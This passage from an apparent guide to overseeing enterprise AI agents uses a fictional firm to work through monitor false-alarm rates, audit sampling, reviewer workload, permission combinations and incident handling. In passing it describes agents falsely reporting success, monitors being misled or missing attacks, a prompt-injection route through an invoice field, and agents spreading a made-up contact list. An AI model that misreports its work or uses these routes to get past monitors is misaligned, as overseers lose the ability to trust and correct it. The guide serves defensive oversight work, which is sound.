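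A second AI model can judge actions that no simple rule covers. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work. Given one transcript with a successful prompt injection and one without, monitors that judged the agent's actions gave the harmful one the higher score about 99% of the time, while monitors that judged the content of the conversation did so 52% of the time, close to chance. A deployer should therefore ask a vendor whether its monitor checks what the agent does or only looks for suspicious text. Pramod and colleagues expect their results to overstate real safety, because real attackers can invent methods that a benchmark lacks.

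A second model isn't always the best tool for monitoring an agent. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that report success when the task has failed. For the same amount of human review, simple classifiers found four to eight times as many of these cases as the best model acting as judge. For high-stakes work, the paper recommends comparing the agent's claim directly with the state of the system. At Tarnbrook, a short program could check every evening that each invoice the agent reports as processed has a draft payment in the accounting system.

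### Why most alerts are false

Suppose that five of the invoice agent's 48,000 tool calls in a month are harmful, and that a monitor catches 90% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On average, it will catch four or five of the harmful calls and raise about 480 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in 100 will be real.

The monitor is still useful, because about one in 108 of the calls it flags is harmful, compared with one in 9,600 of all calls. But if each alert takes five minutes to check, someone spends 40 hours a month on them and sees about 100 false alarms for every real one. That person could easily dismiss the real one as quickly as the rest. In about four months out of ten, the monitor will also miss at least one of that month's five harmful calls.

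The number of false alarms depends mostly on how many harmless calls the monitor examines and how often it wrongly flags them. The table applies the rates that Anthropic measured for the model that reviews its coding agent's actions. That model has a fast first stage and a slower second stage that rechecks whatever the first one flags.

| Monitor | False alarms a month | Harmful calls caught, out of 5 |
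|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 480 | 4 or 5 |
| Anthropic's first stage alone: catches 93%, wrongly flags 8.5% | 4,080 | 4 or 5 |
| Anthropic's two stages together: catch 83%, wrongly flag 0.4% | 192 | About 4 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1%, checks only calls that change something | 160 | 4 or 5 |

The last row shows the improvement that needs the fewest resources. Tarnbrook's agent cannot send data out, so a harmful call is almost certain to be one of the 16,000 a month that change something. OpenAI narrows what it reviews in a similar way. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by the company's coding agent. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted environment and needed no review. The reviewing model checked the other 720 and refused seven.

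#### How good the monitors are

In recent tests, the better model-based monitors caught roughly 80% to 99% of harmful actions and wrongly stopped no more than about 1% of ordinary ones. OpenAI's reviewer refused 90% of synthetic cases in which the agent overstepped its instructions and 99% of synthetic prompt injections, and approved about 99% of real requests from OpenAI staff. Anthropic's reviewer missed 12% of attacks by the safety firm Apollo Research, and Anthropic reduced that to 7% by giving the reviewer more information about the environment it was protecting.

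Those results come mainly from coding agents and from companies testing their own products. OpenAI also found ways to mislead its reviewer into approving commands, and doesn't regard it as a guarantee. Harmless actions and attackers are different in an accounts department, so a deployer can't assume that either rate will hold there.

The effect of a vendor's "1%" false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per invoice or per call. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of Tarnbrook's 8,000 monthly invoices, it raises 80 false alarms a month. If it wrongly flags 1% of calls, each invoice involves six calls, and the errors are independent, it will flag about 470 harmless invoices a month.

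#### Setting the threshold and checking the monitor

Most monitors give each action a score, and the company chooses the score that triggers an alert. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) recommends setting a limit on false alarms and then choosing the threshold that catches the most problems within that limit. If Tarnbrook's financial controller can look into five alerts a day, or 100 a month, the monitor may flag about 0.2% of calls. The finance systems manager can run it on a past month and set the threshold so that about 100 calls exceed it. However, a monitor can stay within an overall limit even if nearly all its false alarms concern foreign suppliers. Staff may then stop taking those alerts seriously, which makes a forged foreign account easier to miss.

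Once the monitor is running, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends checking flagged cases to estimate false alarms and a sample of unflagged cases to estimate misses. Sampling works for common faults but hardly at all for rare harmful calls. A month's unflagged calls contain an average of 0.5 missed harmful calls, and a random sample of 300 would have about a 0.3% chance of including one. To estimate how often the monitor misses such calls, Tarnbrook needs to plant harmful calls in a test copy of the system. It should repeat these tests whenever the vendor updates the monitor's model, because the scores can change.

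#### Alerts that come too late

Pramod and colleagues credit a monitor only if its first alert falls between the agent's first harmful step and the moment the harm is complete. For prompt injections, that window was typically two messages long. In the fraud against supplier 1182, finance didn't release the money until the afternoon, so an alert at noon could have stopped the €3,780 payment. An alert from a nightly scan of the log could only have started the recovery sooner.

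OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal coding agents reviews each session after it ends and sends suspicious ones to people, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). Such reviews can reveal patterns and prevent a repeat, but an action that can't be undone has to be checked before it happens. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance suggests that an alert should be able to pause the agent or automatically reduce its permissions. With a few hundred false alarms a month, Tarnbrook couldn't tolerate stopping the agent each time, but it could hold the payment concerned and let the agent carry on with the other invoices.

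Sorting alerts by severity reduces the work further. Boston and colleagues' sorting rules sent 243 findings to people and more than 10,000 to automatic tracking. Their monitors had failed to detect the planted errors, so these counts are much better evidence of how much reading the rules save than of whether people read the right findings.

### What a clean sample proves

Alerts reveal little about ordinary mistakes, such as a payment matched to the wrong purchase order. To estimate how common those are, the financial controller can check a random sample of finished invoices. If he checks 300 of the month's 8,000 and finds no errors, he can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the month's invoices contain one.

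Let p be the share of all the month's invoices that are wrong. A random invoice is correct with probability 1 − p, and n random invoices are all correct with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean sample becomes. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set that probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

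Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 clean invoices it gives 1%, so up to about 80 of the 8,000 could be wrong. The 95% confidence means that if more than 80 were wrong, a random sample of 300 would include one or more of them at least 95% of the time.

| Random invoices checked, all correct | Upper limit on the error rate | Wrong invoices that could remain in 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | About 800 |
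| 100 | 3% | 240 |
| 300 | 1% | 80 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 24 |

A company that wants more certainty can replace 0.05 in the formula with a smaller number, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends for small medical trials. At 99% confidence, finding no errors in 300 invoices puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 1.5%, or 123 invoices overall. The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* shows with age and sex groups in drug trials. If only 30 of the 300 invoices came from foreign suppliers, the error rate among foreign invoices could still be as high as about 10% at 95% confidence.

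Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that no patient in a trial had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thorough the detection methods were, and the same question applies to invoice checks. If the controller would notice only 70% of errors, 300 clean cases count as about 210, and the limit rises to 1.4%, or 114 invoices.

The cases must also be independent. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against its coding agent with the reviewer switched on. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the success rate below about 0.4%. But the testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each. If repeats of a scenario tend to end the same way, the evidence is closer to 72 independent cases, and the limit rises to about 4%.

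If the controller finds three errors in a sample of 300 invoices, his best estimate is that 1% of all the invoices, or 80, are wrong, with a 95% interval of roughly 17 to 230. The estimate doesn't show which invoices are wrong, so he should also look for the cause. If all three errors date from after a model update, the company can recheck every invoice processed since then.

A sample this size is a poor way to catch fraud. If five of the month's invoices were fraudulent, a random sample of 300 would have only a 17% chance of including any of them.

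### Which cases to pick

| Sample | How Tarnbrook picks it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A computer draws 300 of the 8,000 invoices, each with the same chance | Estimating the error rate |
| Risk-weighted | The reviewer takes more large payments and new suppliers | Finding more errors for the same effort |
| Exception | The reviewer takes every case of a certain kind, such as refused calls and payments to accounts changed in the past 30 days | Checking the most suspicious cases |

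Only the random sample supports an estimate of the error rate for all 8,000 invoices. If the controller picks the invoices that worry him and 5% are wrong, the overall rate could be 0.5%, because he chose invoices that were more likely to be wrong. It could also be higher than 5% if he misjudges which invoices are risky.

Tarnbrook can check risky invoices more heavily and still estimate the total number of errors if it groups invoices by risk. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that the groups don't have to reflect the real risks accurately, as long as the company samples randomly within each one and weights the results by group size. Suppose the controller checks 100 of the month's 600 large payments and finds four errors, then checks 200 of the other 7,400 and finds one. Pooling the samples gives five errors in 300, or about 133 wrong invoices in the month.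 Weighting by group size gives 4% of 600 plus 0.5% of 7,400, or 24 plus 37, for an estimate of 61.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether researchers understand work that AI helped to produce, and advises keeping some audits random so that trends stay visible. It calculates that if 25% of cases would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. By the same formula, if only 1% would fail, the same chance would take 459 audits. When failures are rare, a reviewer who only wants to find one does better to audit cases that show warning signs.

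*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes a more elaborate system that uses a confidence score for each AI decision to choose which ones a person reviews, and adjusts the choice as results come in. It aims to review as few decisions as possible while keeping the share with undetected errors below a set level. The guarantee doesn't depend on the scores being accurate, but every error counts equally towards the limit. A 1% target would allow 80 undetected errors a month at Tarnbrook, whether they were misspelt references or payments to a thief.

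Whatever the method, the sample should come from the mail server rather than the agent's log, because an invoice that the agent overlooked won't appear in the log.

The controller should read the supplier's invoice before seeing what the agent did with it, and then follow the steps in the log. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs alone doesn't reliably catch agents' errors. If an agent guesses the right purchase order without opening it, the payment is correct this time, and a reviewer who sees only the payment would approve it.

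Sampling saves little for the recruitment agent. Reading all 300 applications from a month takes 20 hours, while if a sample of 30 showed no errors, nearly 30 of the 300 applicants could still be wrongly ranked.

### Auditing the controls

The internal auditor has to test the controls directly, since a month without fraud may only mean that nobody sent a forged request. For the invoice agent, the test could have five steps.

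1. **Compare the register with live access.** The auditor obtains the current accounts, keys and permissions from the administrators of the 12 connected systems, not from the agent's technical owner. He looks for access that the register doesn't list, and for register entries that no longer match any running agent.
2. **Re-perform approvals.** He draws 60 of the last quarter's 300 bank changes at random. For each, he reads the request as the clerk saw it, without her decision, and calls the supplier on the number on file. If all 60 were right, up to about 5% of the changes could still be wrong.
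3. **Reconstruct past actions.** He picks some payments from the bank statement and traces them back to the email that started them, which shows whether the log is complete. He also picks some entries from the agent's log and traces them forward to the bank, which shows whether the log is true. If he can't finish one in a few hours, the company would struggle in a real investigation.
4. **Try the stop procedure.** On an ordinary working day, he asks a clerk who has never paused the agent to do it, and times her. The agent makes about five calls a minute, so a ten-minute search for the right button allows 50 more. He then checks in the connected systems that the calls really ended.
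5. **Check that earlier findings were fixed.** He repeats the test that failed last time. A closed ticket shows that someone closed a ticket.

The clerks' approvals need to be tested separately from the agent's work. Much of the evidence comes from the bad requests that the controller plants each month. The auditor should confirm that these tests took place and that somebody acted on the results.

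Lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton suggest going further with agents that have significant authority. According to a summary on PYMNTS, Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues recommend periodic tests under realistic and adversarial conditions to check whether an agent keeps to its restrictions, protects sensitive information, defers to human approval and resists attempts to expand its authority. At Tarnbrook, the auditor could email forged invoices to a test copy of the agent. The copy should have the same model version, instructions and permissions as the live agent, because results from an outdated version are weak evidence of how the current one behaves.

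An overall score can hide a serious failure. An agent with excellent documentation but no working stop button might get a good average. Sure's framework rates 12 areas separately, and a useful agent can still be unfit for use if it is weak in a high-risk area. Tarnbrook could list the test failures that suspend the agent until someone fixes the fault, such as the release of a payment that the accounting system should have refused.

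### What ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 show

Vendors often answer questions about their agents with a certificate or an assurance report. These save a deployer some work, but neither shows whether a particular agent does its job correctly in a particular company.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. An outside certification body checks that the organisation has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, audits itself and corrects its faults. The certificate covers the management system within a stated scope. It is evidence that the software firm has a process for handling errors in its invoice agent, but it gives no error rate, and the scope may exclude the product Tarnbrook bought.

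In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines a service company's controls under American professional standards. The report always covers security and may also cover availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report assesses whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. A Type 2 report is much more useful because it also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months, and lists the exceptions the accountant found.

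Suppose the software firm sends Tarnbrook a Type 2 report. The internal auditor should look for these points:

- whether the system described includes the invoice agent, or only the platform that hosts it
- whether the period covers the current version, since a report that ended in June can't cover a tool added in September
- whether it includes the company that supplies the AI model, because a report may exclude a vendor's own suppliers
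- which controls the report assumes that customers operate themselves, such as removing former employees' access
- which exceptions the accountant found, and what the vendor did about them

The fourth point matters a great deal for agents. The vendor's accountant can confirm that the vendor restricts its own engineers' access to customer data, but doesn't examine whether Tarnbrook gave the agent the right to release payments, or whether the clerk who approved a new bank account called the number on file. Neither document shows that a deployer meets its duties under Article 26 of the AI Act. If the report is recent and covers the right product, Tarnbrook's auditor can rely on it for the vendor's data centre and spend his time on the approvals and permissions that only Tarnbrook controls.

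## How oversight work grows with systems, users and actions

A clerk, a financial controller and an internal auditor can oversee one invoice agent. But Tarnbrook has 40 agents, 12 connected systems and 2,000 staff, and it can't hire three people for each agent. How much oversight work a new agent, system or employee adds depends on the task.

| The work grows with | Tasks | What can increase it suddenly |
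|---|---|---|
| Each agent | Risk assessment, owner and deputy, regular review, control audit | A vendor switches on agents in a product the company already uses |
| Each connected system | Setting up permissions, linking its log to the others, keeping a test copy | The company buys a new application |
| Each user | Access grants, training, removing access when someone leaves | The company opens an assistant to all staff |
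| Each action | Approvals and alerts | A busy season, or a new task for an existing agent |
| Once for the organisation | Policy, register, log store, standard contract terms | A change in the law |

The number of agents can rise without the company deciding to add any. In the TechTarget interview, Baum gives a range of three to ten built-in agents per system. At that rate, Tarnbrook's 12 systems would come with 36 to 120 agents.

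The law rarely sets numbers for this work. The EU AI Act sets a minimum period for keeping logs. For systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces, it generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It sets no number of overseers, approvals or sampled cases for agents like Tarnbrook's. The Act's duties apply to each high-risk system and use, so Tarnbrook has the same duties for its recruitment agent at 3,000 applications a month as at 300, although carrying them out properly takes far longer. A second high-risk agent, such as one that evaluates staff, would need its own overseers, monitoring and notices. The growth in hours therefore comes mostly from how a company chooses to meet its duties.

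### Approval hours for one agent and for 40

If a clerk approved every tool call the invoice agent makes, at one minute each, the 2,400 daily calls would take 40 hours. Reviewing only the 35 requests that Tarnbrook selected, at three minutes each, would take an hour and 45 minutes.

| | Every tool call, one minute each | Selected requests, three minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| One invoice agent | 40 hours a day | 1.75 hours a day |
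| 40 such agents | 1,600 hours a day | 70 hours a day |
| Reviewers needed, at seven hours a day | 229 | 10 |

Approving every call would occupy more than a tenth of Tarnbrook's staff and take six minutes per invoice, in which time a clerk could probably process a simple invoice by hand. More generally, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal paper, argues that oversight can cost so much that it undermines the main reason for using agents, their ability to work on their own. The paper gives no hours, but Tarnbrook's figures show how this could happen.

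Both times per request are assumptions, and three minutes is an average. If each of the five daily bank changes takes ten minutes because the clerk has to phone the supplier, that average leaves her less than two minutes for each of the 30 large payments. A company should time its own reviewers before it decides how many it needs. Most of the 40 agents probably need fewer approvals than the invoice agent. If only eight needed as many and the rest needed none, the selected requests would take 14 hours a day, which is enough work for two reviewers.

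Requiring approval only for selected requests reduces the work per invoice, but the total work still grows with the number of invoices. If Tarnbrook handled twice as many similar invoices, the clerk would get about 70 requests a day. The company could raise the €5,000 limit to keep the number at 35, but it would then pay out more money without individual approval.

Oversight is easier to staff for an assistant that acts only when asked, because its users can approve its actions. If all 2,000 employees used one for 20 tool calls a day and 1.5% of the calls needed approval, there would be 600 requests a day. At three minutes each, these would take 30 hours in total, but employees approving their own requests would spend less than a minute a day on average. Agents that run overnight or work through a shared inbox have no such user, so the company has to provide the reviewers.

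#### Tasks that are quick to do and slow to check

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) discusses research which found that oversight is hardest to scale where tasks are easy to perform but hard to verify. In one of IMDA's cases, the Singapore firm Cyber Sierra built an agent that answers security questionnaires with hundreds of questions, cutting the work from more than 100 hours by hand to 15 minutes. If a person spent two minutes checking each of 300 answers, the checking would take ten hours, 40 times as long as the agent's work. The company would still save about 90 hours, but the checking would limit how many questionnaires it could handle.

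How much checking an agent needs also depends on whether its mistakes are easy to pick out. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 cases in which the agent reads a patient's record and answers an audit question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. The agent also states its confidence, and a rule decides which answers go to a clinician. The researchers chose the cheapest rule that met a reliability target, then tested it on separate cases.

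Two of the models were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% for GPT-5.4 and 72.5% for Sonnet 5. To reach a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. For Tarnbrook's 8,000 monthly invoices, that difference would mean 768 more reviews with GPT-5.4, or about 38 hours a month at three minutes each. The percentages won't carry over to invoices, since clinical audits are much harder and no finance department would accept 76%. But a buyer comparing two agents should run both on its own past cases and count how many a person would have to review, because it can't tell that from accuracy alone.

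### Oversight saturation

Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight saturation" for when agents act faster and at greater scale than people can meaningfully check. Activity grows with the number of agents, so if one invoice agent at Tarnbrook makes five calls a minute, 40 like it would make 200. Reid and colleagues warn that saturation can set in unnoticed, long before a failure gets through.

The estimate of ten reviewers accounts for the hours of work but not for how attention falls as people review more requests. Ten people sharing 1,400 requests would each see 140 a day, four times as many as the invoice clerk, and Anthropic's testers were missing nearly all the dangerous commands after 50. If Tarnbrook limits each person to 35 a day, it needs 40 people to share the same 70 hours of work, at under two hours each.

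Reviewers aren't interchangeable either, because an accounts clerk can't tell whether a warehouse agent has ordered a sensible number of pallets. If each agent needs an approver who knows the work and a trained deputy, Tarnbrook has to train 80 people to do the work of ten.

A team of ten would also have no slack. If one reviewer is ill, the other nine can work only 63 of the 70 hours needed, which leaves 140 requests unreviewed that day. A week's absence leaves 700. The remaining reviewers will be tempted to catch up by reading less.

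To prevent this, Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer for each risk tier. A company can track how long requests wait, alongside the response times and planted-request results it already collects. When the load exceeds the maximum, the system has to slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. For example, Tarnbrook's connector could stop accepting new payment drafts while more than 35 requests wait for the same clerk. Some suppliers would be paid a day late, which is usually better than a clerk approving 60 requests in the last half hour.

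The report also suggests a way to measure the effect of time pressure on clerks' decisions. Tarnbrook could take 50 past requests that clerks decided on a busy day, ask an experienced clerk to decide each one with as much time as she wants, and compare the answers. Differences that cluster in one kind of request, such as those involving foreign bank accounts, show where to add time first.

Adding reviewers creates another difficulty, because people disagree about what is risky. Turan had three AI-generated reviewer personas label the same 125 actions, and they agreed only moderately. The pragmatic persona marked 87 actions as safe, while the cautious one marked 45. Human reviewers may disagree more or less than this, but a company with 40 approvers needs written examples of what to reject, or its protection will depend on who is on duty.

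### Counting permissions and access grants

If each agent could have read, change and delete rights in each system, 40 agents and 12 systems would give 40 × 12 × 3 = 1,440 possible permissions. Each user also has to grant access to an assistant that acts on her behalf. If all 2,000 staff connect one assistant to all 12 systems, they create 24,000 grants, and a second assistant would double that number.

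| Tarnbrook adds | Extra possible agent permissions | Extra user grants for one assistant |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 36 | None, unless it acts for users |
| One connected system | 120 | 2,000 |
| 100 employees | None | 1,200 |

A new system is therefore the most expensive addition, although companies tend to think of it as a single purchase.

Few of the 1,440 possible permissions should exist. The invoice agent needs three: reading email, reading the accounting system and changing records there. If the other agents are similar, Tarnbrook has about 120 permissions to compare with its register. An administrator can export the actual permissions from the 12 systems and review only the differences from the register. This works if the systems block any action that isn't expressly allowed. If a system allows everything by default, the reviewer also has to check the actions for which no permission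 is recorded.

Reviewing 24,000 grants one by one is impractical, since a single pass would take 200 hours at 30 seconds each. Tarnbrook could instead sort its staff into 25 roles, such as accounts clerk or warehouse manager, and decide what each role's assistant may reach in each system. That makes 300 decisions, or 25 hours of work at five minutes each. The most common problem is that roles accumulate access. When one clerk needs access to contracts for a project, an administrator in a hurry adds it to the role, and 30 clerks' assistants can then read the contracts.

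These limits can also be tested by role. In another of IMDA's cases, the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested an internal agent at the property company City Developments Limited, using seven user accounts across four domains of data. That makes 28 combinations, which a small team can test thoroughly. The testers logged in with restricted accounts and gradually asked for information those accounts had no right to see, such as a hotel's quarterly revenue. Testing every employee's account would add little if people in the same role have the same access rights, so Tarnbrook should first check that they do.

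Training time cannot be reduced in the same way. Training each of 2,000 employees for one hour a year takes 2,000 hours, about as much as the ten reviewers work in 29 days.

### Audit samples hardly grow with volume

The financial controller checks about 300 random invoices a month to rule out an error rate of 1%. If Tarnbrook handled ten times as many invoices, he would need to check almost the same number.

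| Invoices a month | Random invoices to check, all correct | Share of all invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 249 | 31% |
| 8,000 | 293 | 3.7% |
| 80,000 | 298 | 0.4% |

The required sample size depends on the chance that a sample misses every error. If 1% of invoices are wrong, each random pick has about a 99% chance of being correct, whether there are 8,000 invoices or 80,000. The total number of invoices matters only when it is small enough for the sample to include a significant share of them. The error rate to rule out matters far more, since ruling out 0.1% instead of 1% takes about ten times as many invoices.

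Sampling work therefore grows with the number of groups that Tarnbrook wants to assess separately. If it samples 300 cases a month from each of 40 agents, it checks 12,000 cases. At four minutes each, that takes 800 hours, or nearly six full-time people. It can avoid most of this work by accepting more uncertainty where mistakes do little harm. With 300 cases from each of eight high-tier agents, 100 from each of 12 medium-tier agents and 30 from each of 20 low-tier agents, the total falls to 4,200 cases, which takes two people. If an agent handles only 50 cases a month, the controller would need six months to collect 300.

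### Risks that appear only in combination

A company can check each agent and each permission separately and still miss a danger that arises from combining them. Twelve systems form 66 possible pairs, and 40 agents form 780.

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how often two skills together give an agent a forbidden combination of abilities, such as reading files and sending data out. Skills are packages of instructions and scripts that people install to extend an agent. Of 1,520 skills from a public registry, 651 passed an individual check. These form 211,575 pairs, and a scanner flagged 22.25% of the pairs for such a combination.

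Most of the flags were false alarms. A person checked 200 of the nearly 79,000 flagged combinations, 20 from each of ten types. Based on that sample, an estimated 18% or so of the flags were real risks, with a 95% interval from 11% to 27%. The checking effort depended on the number of types, as it does for Tarnbrook's invoices. An agent's response to a dangerous combination depended on its model. When directly asked for a harmful download, Claude Haiku 4.5 began it in all 39 trials, while Sonnet 4.6 refused. Skills determine what an agent can reach, so a company that relies on the model to refuse has to test again whenever the vendor changes the model.

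Tarnbrook can use the same method without reviewing every pair. It gives each of its 12 systems three labels, 36 in all: whether the system holds private data, whether outsiders can write in it, and whether it can send data out. A short program then combines the labels of the systems each agent can reach and flags any agent whose systems together have all three properties. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) predicts that the number of tools in a session will rise sharply as companies use teams of agents, which makes checking the combined labels more useful than extending a list of forbidden tools.

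Labels don't catch everything, because agents can infer sensitive information from sources they are allowed to read, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes. A sales assistant with access to calendars, travel bookings and supplier tickets might work out that Tarnbrook plans to buy a competitor, although no document mentions it. Researchers have proposed tracking where information came from, limiting the number of queries and having people approve sensitive conclusions, but none of these is a settled solution.

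#### When one agent reads what another wrote

Suppose Tarnbrook has a second agent that reads only accounting records and emails monthly statements to suppliers. The invoice agent copies invoice numbers from outsiders' emails into those records. If the invoice number field accepts any text, a criminal can put an instruction there, and the statement agent may follow it and send him other suppliers' details. Neither agent looks dangerous on its own. Tarnbrook can close this route by limiting the field to 20 letters and digits and letting the statement agent send each supplier only that supplier's data.

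*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes looking for such cases at the design stage by analysing how the permissions of several agents combine. Tarnbrook's register already lists what each agent can read and change. A program can compare the two columns to find pairs in which one agent can change something the other can read. There will probably be far fewer than 780. Reid and colleagues, who consulted Australian companies in mid-2026, found that organisations rarely connect agents across departments on purpose, but that agents may interact through shared documents, calendars and code.

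Ordinary mistakes can spread the same way. Reid and colleagues describe the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Another model, asked to look it up, created an empty file with the list's name. Other agents treated the file as evidence that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Checking each agent's permissions would not have revealed the problem, because all of them were allowed to create and read files.

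The report therefore recommends testing linked agents together in an isolated copy of their environment. The company starts with a few agents, gradually adds more, and introduces faults such as late or corrupted results to see whether other agents contain the error or pass it on. Because this is expensive, Tarnbrook should test only the linked groups that include a high-tier agent in this way.

### Ways to slow the growth

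#### Shared templates

If a full risk assessment takes 12 hours, assessing 40 agents takes 480 hours. Tarnbrook could instead fully assess eight templates, each with fixed tools and limits, then spend two hours per agent checking how it differs from its template, for a total of 176 hours.

Microsoft's *Governing AI agents at scale* (2026) describes how the company builds controls into the tools that employees use to create agents. The controls are light for agents that only retrieve information and stricter for agents that act. The IT department uses reviews to cover what these controls miss.

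Every agent built from a template also inherits its mistakes. If the finance template lets a proposed bank change take effect without approval, every finance agent has that fault on the same day. Tarnbrook should record the template version in the register and change one agent before the rest. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, expanded its coding agents with similar caution, IMDA reports. It started with its own employees, low-risk systems and no outside connectors. It built central logging and a list of approved connectors during that stage, before it began extending the agents to other agencies.

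#### A central gateway

If every agent connects directly to every system, Tarnbrook could have 480 connections to secure and log. Routing all calls through one gateway would cut that to 52, one for each agent and each system. The gateway can enforce permissions, remove sensitive data and record every call in one format. The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's cases, is adding automatic policy enforcement at its gateway before it allows agents the highest levels of independence.

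A gateway that holds keys to all 12 systems is an attractive target, because whoever takes it over gains the access of all 40 agents. If it goes down at month-end, somebody may set up a direct connection to finish the accounts and forget to remove it. Agents inside vendors' products may never pass through the gateway, so by default MSD confines them to their own vendor's systems.

The cost of central tools may also rise with the number of users. Microsoft sells Agent 365 for $15 per user per month, or $360,000 a year if Tarnbrook licensed all its staff. In the analyst report *Enterprise Agents at Scale*, Berry (2026) concludes that Microsoft's approach can improve control but splits ownership, makes operations more complex and adds usage charges to the licences.

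#### Grouped agents

Five agents with the same template, model and type of work can share one audit sample, which cuts the work to a fifth, but the pooled result can hide an agent that performs differently from the others. If Tarnbrook pooled all 40 agents in a sample of 300, it would check seven or eight cases from each. If one agent got a tenth of its cases wrong and the others made no mistakes, the sample would have nearly an even chance of containing no errors. Before an agent joins a group, the controller should check a separate sample of its work, and the agent should leave the group as soon as someone changes its tools or instructions.

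#### Automated review

A second model can check every action, but people have to deal with what it flags. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.4% of calls raises 192 false alarms a month for the invoice agent and 7,680 for 40 such agents. At five minutes each, reviewing those 7,680 would occupy nearly five people. Automated review takes much less work than approving every action, but the work still grows with the number of actions.

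The reviewing model may also miss the same errors as the agent. Reid and colleagues cite a test of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Using a model from another vendor therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Law at the Speed of AI* adds that monitoring agents face the same risks as the agents they monitor, and that spotting a problem doesn't prevent it.

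### Published counts and staffing

According to Microsoft's Cyber Pulse report, more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies use AI agents. Organisations rarely publish both how many agents they run and how many people oversee them.

The most detailed figures come from slides by Microsoft's IT department, Microsoft (2026), which list more than 500,000 enabled apps and agents for about 200,000 employees. Five part-time administrators originally ran the central AI team, roughly one for every 100,000 apps and agents. The team later included two full-time administrators.

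That ratio is a poor model for other companies because the five administrators set policies and sort out problems, while other teams handle identity, data protection and security, and the agents' owners do much of the daily work. Company policy requires two owners for each agent, although Microsoft doesn't enforce this for the simplest ones. If all 500,000 agents had two owners, the average employee would hold five of these roles. Many of the agents also do very little. Microsoft's *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust* reported in March 2026 that the company's agents produced more than 65,000 responses a day, or about one response per agent every eight days. By comparison, Tarnbrook's invoice agent makes 2,400 tool calls in a day.

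Microsoft keeps the work manageable largely by avoiding individual reviews of most agents. It approves low-risk agents automatically, publishes somewhat riskier ones while it reviews them, and holds the next group until it has approved them. The riskiest need a special exception. Microsoft deletes a personal agent when its owner leaves, while teams must periodically confirm that they are still responsible for theirs. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026) reports that the company considers manual reviews impractical at this scale and uses rules, scripts and bulk actions instead, and describes the arrangement as unfinished.

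IMDA's cases include smaller and more typical organisations. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, runs 26 agents around the clock in almost all its departments. For its first agent that talks to outsiders, employees check each incoming message before the agent receives it. This work increases with every visitor, and the company expects to drop the check as the agent improves. MSD, with 75,000 employees, sorts agents into five levels of independence and uses a quick approval process for the lower levels, but the case study doesn't include the number of agents at MSD.

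None of these sources gives the hours people spend on oversight, some of which go to coordination. A Microsoft manager told Redmond Channel Partner that the hardest part was establishing a weekly routine in which IT, security, identity, product and business teams worked from the same facts, though she had expected it to be the technology. If six people at Tarnbrook met for an hour every week, that would take about 300 hours a year, not counting the time spent reviewing invoices.

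## Stopping an agent and handling an incident

Pressing Tarnbrook's stop button is only the first step in handling an incident, even if an audit has shown that the button works. The agent may still have valid keys and payments waiting for release, and it may have changed records that other software uses.

### Two hours of wrong bank details

Suppose Tarnbrook had not set its limits on bank details, so the invoice agent could write them directly to supplier records. At 09:00 the software firm installs a faulty update that makes the agent enter the previous supplier's bank account for each supplier. Every number belongs to a real account, so the accounting system accepts them all. At 11:00 a clerk notices that two suppliers share an account.

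The agent handles 50 invoices an hour, or 400 in an eight-hour day. If each invoice came from a different supplier, 100 records need checking. The payment drafts for those suppliers total about €126,000, at €1,260 each. Comparing a record with its history and restoring the old number takes perhaps three minutes, so all 100 take five hours. One clerk starting at 11:00 would finish at 16:00, but finance releases the day's payments at 15:30.

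An hourly cap of ten changes to bank details would have let through ten wrong records by 10:00 and 20 by 11:00.

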